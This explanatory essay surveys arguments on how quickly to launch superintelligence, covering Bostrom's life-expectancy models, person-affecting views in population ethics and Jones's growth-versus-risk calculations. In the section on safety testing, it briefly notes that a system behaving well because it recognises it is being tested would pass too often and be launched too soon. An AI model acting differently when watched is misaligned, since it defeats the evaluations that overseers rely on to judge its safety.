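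Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have a self-interested reason to want AI sooner than young, comfortable people do. They have less to lose if the launch goes wrong, and the old and sick are less able to wait. He grants that people also care about others. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren may prefer an earlier one for hers, and he expects these concerns to roughly cancel out.

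Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less time to wait, because life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Poor countries have younger populations, so the gap is smaller when measured by the average number of years that people now alive have left, but it does not close. His argument also depends on the treatment reaching the poor soon after the launch. If it reached rich countries decades earlier, many of the people with the least to lose would also gain the least.

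Many policymakers give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, a view called *prioritarianism*. To apply it here, they must decide how age affects how badly off someone is. Bostrom distinguishes four ways it could, and tests the first three on a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who both have a genetic condition that will kill them at 30. There is only one dose of a therapy that would let either of them live to 50.

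| What makes a person worse off | Who has the stronger claim to the dose? | Effect on the best pace for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer years left | The 20-year-old | Faster |
| Fewer years already lived | The 10-year-old | Pulls towards slower |
| A shorter life in total | Neither | Faster in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Dying before about seventy (the "full cup") | Neither | Much slower |

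Bostrom finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim merely because he has lived fewer years. Both will die at 30 without the dose and would gain twenty years from it. Bostrom thinks total lifespan better captures what people have in mind when they favour the young.

Counting total lifespan favours speed in rich countries because people now around 80 will have the shortest lives overall if life expectancy keeps rising as it has. Children can expect decades of medical progress, and centenarians have already lived longer than most children will. In poor countries many infants die, so newborns also have short expected lives. Bostrom doesn't say whether counting total lifespan still favours speed once those countries are included.

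The "full cup" is the idea that dying before about seventy is bad, but living much longer adds little. If that is true, it favours waiting. A successful launch would be worth less, because much of its benefit is extra years after seventy. The old would have little to lose or gain in length of life, while an early launch that goes wrong could stop the young from reaching seventy.

Bostrom separates this idea from the "fair innings" argument, which he traces to John Harris (1985) and Alan Williams (1997). On that argument, someone who dies before reaching a normal lifespan has had less than their fair share of years, so health services should give priority to people who have not yet reached that age. The argument is about fairness between people, and it doesn't imply that an eighty-first year lacks value. If most people lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably become 500 years, while a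 full cup would still be seventy.

He suspects that the full cup appeals to people because old age now tends to bring illness, loneliness and loss of independence. Rejuvenation would remove many of the reasons the years after seventy seem less valuable.

He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over. The researchers asked how much of a remaining year the patients would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who would have made decisions for them consistently underestimated how reluctant the patients were to lose time. Asked again a year later, the survivors would give up even less.

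These answers are evidence against the claim that time after seventy is nearly worthless, since anyone who believed that should be willing to trade much of it for relief from illness. They don't show that a year at 81 is worth as much as a year at 30, because the question compared sick time with healthy time at the same age. They also don't show how much patients would value living for centuries, since the question was only about months.

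### Harmed, or only not helped?

Suppose a government slows AI, which delays a cancer cure by two years, and a woman with cancer dies during the delay. If she would have received the cure without the slowdown, the government's decision left her worse off. People disagree about whether the government harmed her or only failed to help her.

Those who say a compulsory pause on AI harms the people who die before the benefits arrive compare the government to a man who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. The disease kills the patient, but the gunman has plainly harmed her. A compulsory pause also uses force to stop people who would have helped, unlike a company that decides not to do medical research.

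Others compare a government that slows AI to a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure, or to an agency that rejects the grant application that would have paid for it. Patients may be angry with the scientist or the agency, but they cannot sue them as they could sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer. On this view, nobody has a right to a discovery that no one has made, and calling the slowdown a harm means demanding a stronger justification for it than a failure to help would need.

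The gunman case shows that blaming the disease is not always enough to excuse the person who blocked the treatment. But a government that slows AI may have the same good reason as someone who delayed the ten patients' cure for fear that rushing it would kill them all. It could then be justified in harming the woman with cancer. *Where's the Harm in Dying?* similarly holds that shooting a man trapped in a burning car, at his request, harms him but is justified because it spares him a worse death. A government could try to justify a slowdown to the woman by showing that the extra two years made the launch safer. If they did not, she would have died waiting for no good reason.

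## Do person-affecting views always favour speed?

Person-affecting views do not always favour speed, and how strongly they do depends on which people they count. They make a delay look much worse than the total view does, because they count the people who die during the wait and give no weight to the happy people who might be born later. But an early launch that goes wrong would kill the same living people, and most person-affecting views also give weight to future people who would suffer.

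### Happy and miserable lives

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson put the idea in a slogan: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Few people who like the slogan are neutral about making miserable people. A couple who know that any child of theirs would live in constant agony have a strong moral reason not to have one. If they know that the child would be happy, they may choose either way. *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (Frick 2014) defends this pair of judgements, which philosophers call the *procreation asymmetry*.

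The neutral half fits how people usually think about policy. Frick quotes the philosopher John Broome, who spent almost fifteen years arguing against it and still finds it intuitive. When a government makes roads safer, the people it saves go on to have descendants, whose total wellbeing is generally far greater than that of the people saved. Yet nobody counts those descendants when valuing safer roads.

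In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, a talk at the Global Priorities Institute, Thomas (2019) gives the usual reason for treating the two cases differently. If a couple create a child whose life is bad, the child is a victim and has a complaint against them, but if they decide against creating a happy child, there is no victim to complain.

Two principles also support the neutral half. The first is that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for somebody. The second is that existing can't be better for a person than never existing, because if they had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. But the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) notes in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that similar reasoning implies that existing can't be worse for a person than never existing. Creating a child who lives in agony would then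 not make the world worse. Anyone who wants both halves of the asymmetry has to explain why misery counts against creating someone when happiness doesn't count in favour.

### Who counts?

Person-affecting views separate people whose wellbeing counts in the ordinary way from people whom Thornley calls "extra". They draw the line in different places:

- *Presentism* counts people alive now, and treats everyone born later as extra.
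- *Necessitarianism* counts people who will exist whatever we choose.
- *Actualism* counts people who will actually exist, given what we do choose.
- *Comparativism* takes two outcomes at a time and counts the people who exist in both.

On related views, we should minimise harm, measured by how far each person's life falls short of the best life that person could have had. On these views, an outcome cannot harm anyone who doesn't exist in it. Bostrom's 2026 paper is presentist, so its results need not hold on every person-affecting view.

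Person-affecting views also differ over whether the happiness of extra people can excuse making others worse off. Suppose Nicholas would have to drop from 100 units of wellbeing to 99 for Vivianne to exist and have a wonderful life. This is wrong on *hard* views and permissible, but not required, on *soft* views. If a long pause in AI development were slightly worse for the living on balance, but made it more likely that humanity would have happy descendants, the pause would be wrong on a hard view and permissible on a soft one.

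Hard views can be very difficult to accept. Thornley describes a case, suggested by a referee, in which the present generation will live wonderful lives whatever happens, but later generations will exist only if one person puts up with the small pain of scratching a finger. If wellbeing is all that matters, a hard view implies that the scratch is wrong, however many happy lives depend on it.

### Slowing AI changes who is born

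Johansson discusses an example in which a woman called Wilma can create Will now or Liam later. Will would have a good life with a painful illness, and Liam would have a better life without one. As with the woman who could wait for an infection to clear, waiting would produce a different child, not a healthier Will. Creating Will therefore seems to harm nobody, yet most people think Wilma has a moral reason to wait. This is Derek Parfit's *non-identity problem*. Some philosophers respond by doubting the judgement that Wilma has a reason to wait, and *Couldn’t Be Happier* (2025) raises a new worry about it.

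Decisions about the pace of AI have the same effect on a far larger scale. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so a couple who conceive a day later will almost certainly have a different child. A slowdown would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, hardly anyone born would have existed without the slowdown.

Bostrom argues in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste* that any action that significantly affects the future will very probably change which people come into existence, so there will typically be no future people whom it makes better or worse off. He allows one exception, for embryos and fetuses, which are not yet persons but may become persons whose lives our choices affect.

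So necessitarianism counts almost the same people as presentism. It also counts babies already conceived, and perhaps some conceived soon after the decision, before its effects have spread.

Counting only people who would exist with or without a slowdown also limits how much harm a delay can do. Suppose a slowdown moves a cure from 2040 to 2060, and a woman whose parents met because of the slowdown dies of the disease in 2059. The slowdown did not harm her, because without it she would never have existed. The total harm stops growing once everyone who counts has died, so a delay of 300 years does no more harm than a delay of 150.

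Some person-affecting views reject this. *Narrow* views allow Wilma to create either child, but *wide* views require her to wait, because they treat Will and Liam as if they were one person who could have a better or a worse life. On a wide view, the woman who dies in 2059 has a counterpart in the faster world who would have received the cure, and the difference between their lives counts against the slowdown.

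Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, used "wide" for a more ambitious idea, that existing can benefit the person who exists. If that is right, a world with more happy people contains more benefits, and extinction again becomes a vast loss. Who benefits still matters on this view, but making happy people is no longer neutral, and the view's implications for AI could be close to those of the total view.

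### What a delay costs on each version

| Whose wellbeing counts | What a delay costs | Who bears the cost | How bad extinction is |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | Forfeited cures and extra years, and a later start for those who survive the wait | The living, especially the old and the sick | As bad as the death of everyone alive |
| People who exist at either pace (narrow) | The same | The living, and babies already conceived | The same, plus the loss to those babies |
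| People who actually exist (narrow) | The same for the living, but nothing for people who exist because of the delay | Mainly the living | As bad as the deaths it causes; if humanity survives, its descendants also count |
| Wide versions | The same for the living, plus any fall in the quality of later lives | The living, and whoever is born later | As bad as the deaths it causes; the absence of happy generations is no loss |

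The table leaves out future misery, which any of these views can also count.

Actualism is little use to a government that hasn't yet decided whether to slow AI, because whose happiness counts depends on the decision. If humanity slows down and survives, the people born afterwards exist because of the slowdown, and their happiness counts in its favour. If humanity hurries and survives, different people exist, and their happiness counts in favour of hurrying. Thornley notes that a version called strong actualism can require us to create someone if we do create them, and forbid it if we don't.

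Person-affecting views don't always favour speed, because every version counts the living, and they can have good reason to wait. About 0.75% of people die each year. Suppose a launch today has an 80% chance of going well, and everyone who lives to see a good launch gains equally from it. After a year's wait, 99.25% of the people alive today would still be alive to gain. Leaving aside the few decades they already have ahead of them, the wait is worthwhile for the living as a group if it raises the chance of success above 80% ÷ 0.9925, or about 80.6%. Even presentism therefore favours waiting if a year of safety research can do that, and otherwise favours launching now.

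The risk of creating miserable lives is another reason to wait. Thomas asks us to think of Adam as the current generation. Adam can keep what he has, in which case three people will be born with slightly bad lives, or he can give something up so that three different people are born with good lives. Even on many narrow views, he should make the sacrifice, because the people with bad lives would have complaints that could outweigh his. If a hurried launch would create many miserable lives and a careful one would not, a person-affecting view could require a long delay, even if that greatly harmed people who need the cures now.

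The same concern can count in favour of extinction. In another of Thomas's cases, we can leave Adam alone in the world or add Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, and Abel, whose life would be slightly bad. If only complaints matter, we should add nobody, since Abel would have a complaint if we created him, and Eve and Cain would have none if we didn't create them. Any long human future will include some bad lives, so this reasoning seems to imply that extinction would be better.

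Thomas does not find that compelling. He borrows Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. Eve's and Cain's happiness cannot require us to create them, but it can justify creating them along with Abel. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* similarly holds that future suffering gives us a requiring reason and future happiness only a permitting one. This removes the duty to end humanity, but it does not create a duty to save it for the sake of happy descendants.

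### Adding up under uncertainty

Nobody choosing a pace for AI knows whether the launch will succeed, and Thomas says that existing theories of the asymmetry had almost nothing to say about risk. He offers three principles for extending them:

1. For each person, what matters is how likely they are to get one level of wellbeing under one option and another level under the other.
2. However events turn out, what matters is how many people gain or lose by each amount, not which people they are.
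3. Multiplying everyone by the same factor, with the same pattern of interests, does not change which option is right.

Thomas proves that anyone who accepts these principles and a theory of choices whose outcomes are certain is committed to a theory of risky choices.

He applies this to the wide, hard view, which he thinks is probably the most popular kind. To compare two outcomes, this view adds up the effect on people who exist in both, the effect on an equal number of people who exist in only one or the other, and any misery among the surplus people in the larger population. When the outcomes are uncertain, it uses expected numbers of people and expected total wellbeing.

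Suppose that waiting cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, and that if humanity survives, 10¹⁷ more people will live equally good lives at either pace. Thornley uses that number for a future with ten billion people on Earth in each century for a billion years. Waiting raises the expected number of later people from 8 × 10¹⁶ to 9 × 10¹⁶. On this view, the happiness of the surplus people doesn't count in favour of waiting, and the other later people fare equally well at either pace, so the choice depends only on the interests of people alive now.

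If the risk stays at 20% but waiting makes every later life a millionth better, the gain across 8 × 10¹⁶ expected lives is worth as much as 80 billion whole lives. That is dozens of times what the living lose by a year's delay, even if each person who dies during that year would have had 1,400 more years. If waiting made later lives a millionth worse, the loss would count just as heavily against delay. On a wide view, a huge future can therefore outweigh the interests of the living even though nobody has a duty to bring it about. The result depends on whether the pace of AI makes later lives better or worse, which a government would find very hard to predict to within a millionth.

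This calculation compares only two options, but a government might have to choose between launching now, launching in ten years and never launching. Thomas warns that the asymmetry can rank three options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. He suggests borrowing methods from voting theory, where majority preferences can form the same kind of circle.

### Frick's conditional reasons

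Frick explains the asymmetry by comparing creating a person with making a promise. We have a reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Similarly, our reasons to give people good lives depend on those people existing. The rule is roughly "if you create someone, make sure that their life is worth living". Parents break this rule if they create a miserable child, but not if they create a happy one or have no children. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticise the account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* but find it more plausible than earlier ones.

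The rule so far gives Wilma no reason to wait, because she would satisfy it by creating either child. Frick therefore adds a Selection Requirement, under which anyone choosing between two possible people has reason to create the one for whom they can better meet the standard that will apply if that person exists. Wilma should then choose Liam over Will, although she has no duty to create anyone. Applied to AI, this gives humanity a reason to choose the pace that is better for later generations, but no reason to ensure that later generations exist.

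The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks that Frick assumes what he needs to prove. Frick accepts that if a woman would be miserable, we have a reason not to create her, even though she will never exist if we act on it. In *Against Conditional Beneficence*, Chappell replies that if a woman would be happy, we could equally have a reason to create her. A defender can again answer that only the miserable woman would have a complaint, but that assumes only complaints matter, which Chappell denies. Frick does not claim to have a decisive argument against people who treat happiness and misery alike, and he thinks he doesn't need one because so many people find the asymmetry plausible.

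Chappell also finds the comparison with promises insulting. Keeping a promise is no better than never having made it, so by this analogy a happy life would be no better than no life. Frick can reply that his claim concerns only the reasons wellbeing gives us. He also argues separately that the asymmetry is compatible with caring about humanity's survival.

The Selection Requirement has a more technical problem. Suppose one possible child has a genetic condition that limits how well her life can go, and she would reach that limit. Another would have a much better life, but one slightly worse than the best possible for him. Only the first child's life fully meets its own standard, so the rule seems to favour creating her. Chappell suggests that Frick could restrict the rule to people we would naturally measure on the same scale. The restricted rule would cover most choices between human generations,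 but might not cover a choice between ordinary humans and descendants whom AI had given far greater capacities.

### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley believes that every person-affecting view fails, and gives his reasons in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (2024), published under the initials EJT. He begins with an argument by his colleague Tomi Francis that creating happy people makes the world better. In Francis's example, a hundred people already exist and ten billion more might.

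| Outcome | The hundred | The ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Never exist |
| B | 41 | 41 |
| C | 40 | 100 |

B seems better than A, because the hundred are better off and the newcomers have good lives. C seems better than B, because the hundred lose only one unit each while the ten billion newcomers gain 59 each. So C is better than A, although C differs from A only by adding the happy newcomers. A defender can reply that B is better than A only when C is unavailable, because choosing B over C is unjust to the ten billion. Thornley doubts that this is much of an injustice when the newcomers in B fare exactly as well as everyone else.

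A defender could also accept that happy people make the world better but deny that anyone has a duty to create them. On this view, extinction would be a great loss, but the living would have no duty to prevent it by waiting longer for their cures. Thornley's main dilemma is meant to rule out this view as well.

Suppose we can create Amy with a barely good life, at welfare level 1, or Bobby with a wonderful one, at level 100. Narrow views permit either. Thornley adds a third option, creating both at level 10. If a narrow view still permits creating Amy alone, it permits a choice that is worse for her than the third option and leaves out Bobby, who would also have had a good life. If it permits creating both, it permits lowering Bobby's welfare by 90 levels so that Amy can have a mediocre life. If it permits only creating Bobby at level 100, then creating Amy alone, which was permissible before,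 becomes wrong because of an added option that is itself impermissible.

The last of these is probably the easiest for a defender to accept. When the choice was between Amy at 1 and Bobby at 100, Amy could not have been better off. Adding the option of creating both gives her a complaint, because she could now have had 10. Thornley finds it strange that a forbidden option could change what else we may do, but on a view built around complaints, a person's complaints naturally depend on what else was possible.

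On wide views, we must create Bobby if we have to choose between creating him and creating Amy. These views face a problem when the decision comes in stages. Suppose pulling one lever creates Amy, and pulling another later prevents Bobby from existing. Each pull is permissible on its own, since we may choose whether to create a happy person. But if the levers are tied together, so that we must pull both or neither, pulling both is wrong. So either tying the levers together makes a moral difference, or whether we may decline to create Bobby depends on what we did about Amy, perhaps many years earlier. Governments also set the pace of AI through many separate decisions, so on a wide view a ten-year pause might be wrong even though ten one-year pauses with the same result would be permissible.

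One reply is that the permissibility of having a child depends on whether we knew at the start that both choices were coming. Thornley answers that this still makes it depend on past choices that don't affect the child. Lukas Gloor, commenting on the post, rejects the demand for a complete theory. He compares person-affecting ethics to ordinary views about parenthood. On those views, people may decline to have children, but they shouldn't choose an unhappy child when they could easily have had a happier one, and they must look after the children they have. These rules forbid serious disregard for possible people without ranking every way of creating them.

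Gloor's reply may be enough for someone deciding whether to have children. It is less helpful to a government choosing between AI policies that affect billions of possible people, because Gloor doesn't say how much weight those people's quality of life should have against the lives of people dying now. Still, implausible results alone don't refute person-affecting views, since Thornley acknowledges that every rule for adding up wellbeing across populations has at least one.

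### Splitting a person in two

In Thornley's other challenge, surgeons can either leave a woman called Anna alone or split her brain and put each half into a copy of her body. If they leave her alone, she will have a life worth 80. If they split her brain, she will have 70 before the operation, and her two successors, Lefty and Righty, will have 100 each. Both will have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness will continue into theirs.

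If Lefty and Righty are extra people, a hard view forbids the operation. But the operation seems good for Anna. If Lefty alone survived it, Anna would have gained a wonderful continuation of her life, and it is hard to see how she could be worse off because Righty survived too.

Each successor could instead count for half. Thornley tests this with different numbers. Suppose Anna can have 80 without an operation, or 10 followed by successors at 90 and 10. The operation seems better for her, since 10 followed by 90 alone would be better than 80. An operation that gives her 10 and each successor 60 seems better still, because the total is higher and more equally shared. But if successors count for half, this second operation is worth only 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, less than the 80 she would have without it, so a hard view forbids it.

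The last possibility is that both successors count in full. Then making happy successors is good, and person-affecting views have many of the total view's problems. Thornley imagines people who split every seventy years, a little like amoebae, so that everyone in the far future is continuous with somebody alive now. If we add up wellbeing and weight it by probability, the living must make their own lives barely worth living for an eight in ten million chance of securing a billion-year future. The total view implies the same sacrifice for ordinary descendants, and one of the main attractions of person-affecting views is that they avoid this.

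A defender can reply that the amoeba-like people would be making the sacrifice for themselves, whereas the total view requires it for the sake of strangers who need never exist. Thornley says he has no further argument, only that this gives him little comfort when the sacrifice is so large and the chance of success so small.

The reply identifies a real difference, but person-affecting views can still favour long-shot gambles. In 2003 Bostrom considered whether people now alive might enjoy billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. He observed that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means, so extra wealth may soon stop adding much happiness. But he saw no clear reason why the benefits of longer life and greater mental powers must also level off. If they don't, even a small chance of such a life could outweigh all of a living person's other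 interests.

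## How much risk would the interests of living people justify?

Bostrom (2026) finds that launching superintelligence would raise the life expectancy of people alive today even if it had a 97% chance of killing them all, provided the only alternative were never to launch it. If people can wait while researchers make it safer, he finds that the risk worth taking is much lower, though often still high.

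### Launch now or never

Bostrom first compares launching at once with never launching. Without superintelligence, he gives the average living person 40 more years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, the same person can expect 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

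(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and that is true for any x below about 97%.

A smaller benefit would justify much less risk. If success gave people only 20 extra years, x would have to be below 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the limit would be about 67%.

The limit also depends on how bad failure would be. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of building one could be even higher than 97%. But it might also keep people alive in conditions worse than death, a possibility the model leaves out. If failure were as bad for each person as success would be good, the limit would fall to about 49%.

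### How long to wait

The 97% figure says little about whether to slow down, because people who wait can still launch later. In Bostrom's next model they choose the date. If the launch happens t years from now, a person alive today can expect to live another

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

years, where:

- m₀ is the mortality hazard before the launch, meaning the yearly rate at which people die. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, which gives 40 expected years.
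- m₁ is the mortality hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a yearly fall of 5% makes r about 0.0513.

The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. In the second term, e^(−m₀t) is their chance of still being alive when it happens, the bracket is the chance that it goes well, and dividing by m₁ multiplies by 1,400 years. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens after

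t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and safety work cuts that risk by 5% a year, to 47.5% after one year and about 45% after two. The formula then gives (1/0.0513) × ln(0.5 × 0.0763 / 0.0243), or about 8.8 years.

| Launch after | Risk at launch | Share of today's people still alive | Life expectancy today |
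|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 100% | 700 years |
| 8.8 years | 32% | 80% | 774 years |
| 20 years | 18% | 61% | 713 years |
| 50 years | 4% | 29% | 414 years |

At first, each year of delay adds about 36 years to living people's life expectancy by making the launch safer, and subtracts about 16 because some of them die before it. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, since there is less risk left to remove. After 8.8 years the gain and the loss are equal, at about 23 years each, and further delay lowers life expectancy. Even so, any wait of up to about 21 years is better for living people than launching at once.

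Faster safety work would help living people more than choosing the best launch date. If the risk fell by 10% a year instead of 5%, the best wait would be 9.4 years, the risk at launch would be 19%, and life expectancy would be about 910 years. That is 136 years more than at the 5% rate. At that slower rate, waiting 8.8 years instead of launching at once adds 74 years.

The table below gives the best wait for other starting risks. The 5% row follows from the formula, and the other rows are Bostrom's.

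| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

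Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate rate. If it hardly falls, waiting achieves little, and if it falls very fast, a short wait is enough. With no safety progress at all, launching immediately is the better choice in the basic model even at a 95% risk, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years of life gives an expected 70 years, compared with 40 without launching.

The constant mortality hazard overstates how many people would die during a wait. At a hazard of 1/40, about 2.5% of people die each year, but the real figure is about 0.75%, because most people die late in life. In the model, about 1.6 billion of today's eight billion people die over 8.8 years. At present death rates, about 530 million would. This difference affects the best launch date, because whether to wait another year depends on how many people will die during it. People alive today will die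 at a higher rate as they grow older. If that rate had reached 1% a year by launch, the same formula would put the best wait at about 23 years and the risk at launch at about 15%.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds complications one at a time; some lengthen the best wait and others shorten it. In the 50% case, discounting future years at 1% a year lengthens the best wait from 8.8 years to 11.2, and discounting at 3% lengthens it to 15.3. The wait grows because discounting reduces the value of the centuries a good launch would bring much more than the value of the next few decades, which a bad launch would take away. McMahan's idea that people have a weaker stake in their distant future has the same effect on the formula, so someone whose links to their later self weaken by 1% a year should also want to wait 11.2 years.

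If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the 15.3 years fall to 5.7. Discounting future years can then favour an earlier launch, because each year of waiting postpones a better life. If life after the launch were ten times as good, the best wait would be 8.3 years without discounting and about five months with it.

Making that life even longer or better has a limited effect on the best wait. Replacing 1,400 years with a million shortens it only from 8.8 years to 8.2. Once success is worth vastly more than ordinary life, people do best by maximizing their chance of reaching it, and waiting while the risk is high improves that chance. The best wait is much longer when the benefit is small. It would be about 30 years if success extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60.

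Most people are also cautious about gambling with their lives. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them on the spot. He therefore adds a utility function in which extra years matter less to someone who already has many:

u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here x is the discounted, quality-adjusted length of a life, and γ (gamma) measures caution. Studies in health economics suggest a γ of about 0.26. At that value, a life twice as long is worth only 1.67 times as much, so a person would need about a 60% chance of winning to bet their remaining years on doubling them. Adding this caution to 3% discounting and doubled quality of life lengthens the best wait from 5.7 years to about 9.1, with a 31% risk at launch.

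These adjustments can reverse the answer. If the risk is 50% and never falls, launching now is the best choice in the basic model. Discounting at 3% makes never launching the best choice, and doubling the quality of later life makes launching now best again. The acceptable level of risk in these models therefore depends on one's beliefs about safety progress and preferences about one's own future.

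### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far safety has improved at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after developers had built a system capable of superintelligence but before they had fully deployed it. Until that system exists, researchers must work on weaker ones and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly, run it under restrictions and use it to help with the research. They would solve the easiest problems first, and progress would then slow.

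In one of Bostrom's scenarios, such a system is five years away. The risk falls by 5% a year until the system is ready, then at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. A risk that starts at 50% would be 39% when the system was ready, 27% after the first four months and 20% a year later. With the discounting, quality and caution described above, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops from 25% to 5%.

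If the decision-maker can also speed up the first stage, the best plan in this scenario is to skip the five years, pause for 1.3 years and launch. The risk would then be about 26%, but the launch would come five years sooner. If the risk starts at 80%, however, the best plan in the model is to take the full five years and then pause for another 2.2.

This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then being ready to slow down before full deployment. The advice depends on developers being able to pause at that point. Bostrom says it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead is a few months. A developer that stopped alone for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead before the pause ended. If nobody can arrange a pause longer than the lead allows, developing quickly gives up the slower safety gains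 made during development without securing the faster ones available just before deployment.

Safety tests would make a fixed launch date unnecessary. In the paper's testing model, the system's initial risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing the test. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. The best plan is therefore to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working on safety if it keeps failing.

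Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on the results. The tests must also measure what they are supposed to measure. A system that behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested would pass more often than the model allows for, and people would launch it too soon.

### Jones's dilemma

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Chad Jones began by asking how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth, rather than longer lives. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it has a 1% chance of killing everyone. A year of life for the average American is worth about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. As people grow richer, they value another year of life more relative to another rise in consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life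 is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 10% growth rate is ten times the 1% yearly risk.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, they should use the AI for 40 years, grow 55 times richer and accept a total extinction risk of one in three. If wellbeing has an upper limit, the time may fall to 4.5 years and the total risk to 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all under either assumption.

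The highest acceptable risk is much greater if AI lengthens lives as well as raising incomes. In a second model, the risk comes all at once, AI raises yearly growth from 2% to 10%, and wellbeing has the same upper limit. The highest acceptable risk is then 4.9%, and even infinite consumption raises it only to 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, so that people can expect to live 200 years instead of 100, they should accept a risk of up to 29%. Extra years can still benefit people who are so rich that more money may be of little use to them.

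Most of that 29% comes from the longer life. Jones discounts the future at an effective rate of 1% a year, which makes a life of 100 expected years worth 50 and one of 200 worth about 67. A 75% chance of the longer life is therefore worth about as much as the shorter life for certain, so doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 25%. Under Bostrom's undiscounted rule, the same doubling would justify a risk of up to 50%.

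When Jones gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. But he compares a world that uses AI with one that never gets its medical benefits. If a safer launch could bring the same benefits a few years later, future generations would lose almost nothing. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk is as low as possible, and that his calculations would apply only then. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, extended the model to include growth without AI and pauses for safety work. After correcting a coding error in 2025, Houlden found that pausing was best for some settings.

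In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) later asked what people should pay to make AI safer, assuming that someone will build it. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones supposed that half of the risk cannot be removed at any level of spending, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. If the danger is ten years away, the best policy in this model is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year until it arrives, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

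He also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, although in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending achieved too little. None of these figures includes the value of future generations. So even people who care only about the living have reason to spend heavily on safety, and in Bostrom's model, faster safety progress would help the living most.

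### Longer lives without superintelligence

Waiting harms living people in Bostrom's model because they keep dying at today's rate. If ordinary medicine, or AI well short of superintelligence, made people live much longer, they would lose less by waiting. In the 50% case, halving the mortality hazard to 1/80 would lengthen the best wait from 8.8 years to 19.4.

Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could delay the best launch date considerably, and adds that foreseeing it would be enough. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, waiting fifty years for a safe launch would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He also models a fall in mortality to 1/1,400 once the capability exists. With 3% discounting, the best pauses grow longer, but not dramatically, because most of the safety gains come early and discounting still makes later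 benefits worth less. With 1.5% discounting, some become very long.

Critics of the paper object that Bostrom never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine is. He models safety progress in eight scenarios and at several rates, but his main results assume that mortality stays at its current level. Bostrom replied that longevity medicine has progressed slowly and that expensive treatments might not reach enough people to change the result. He thinks weaker AI might speed up this progress, and sees that as another reason to pause late.

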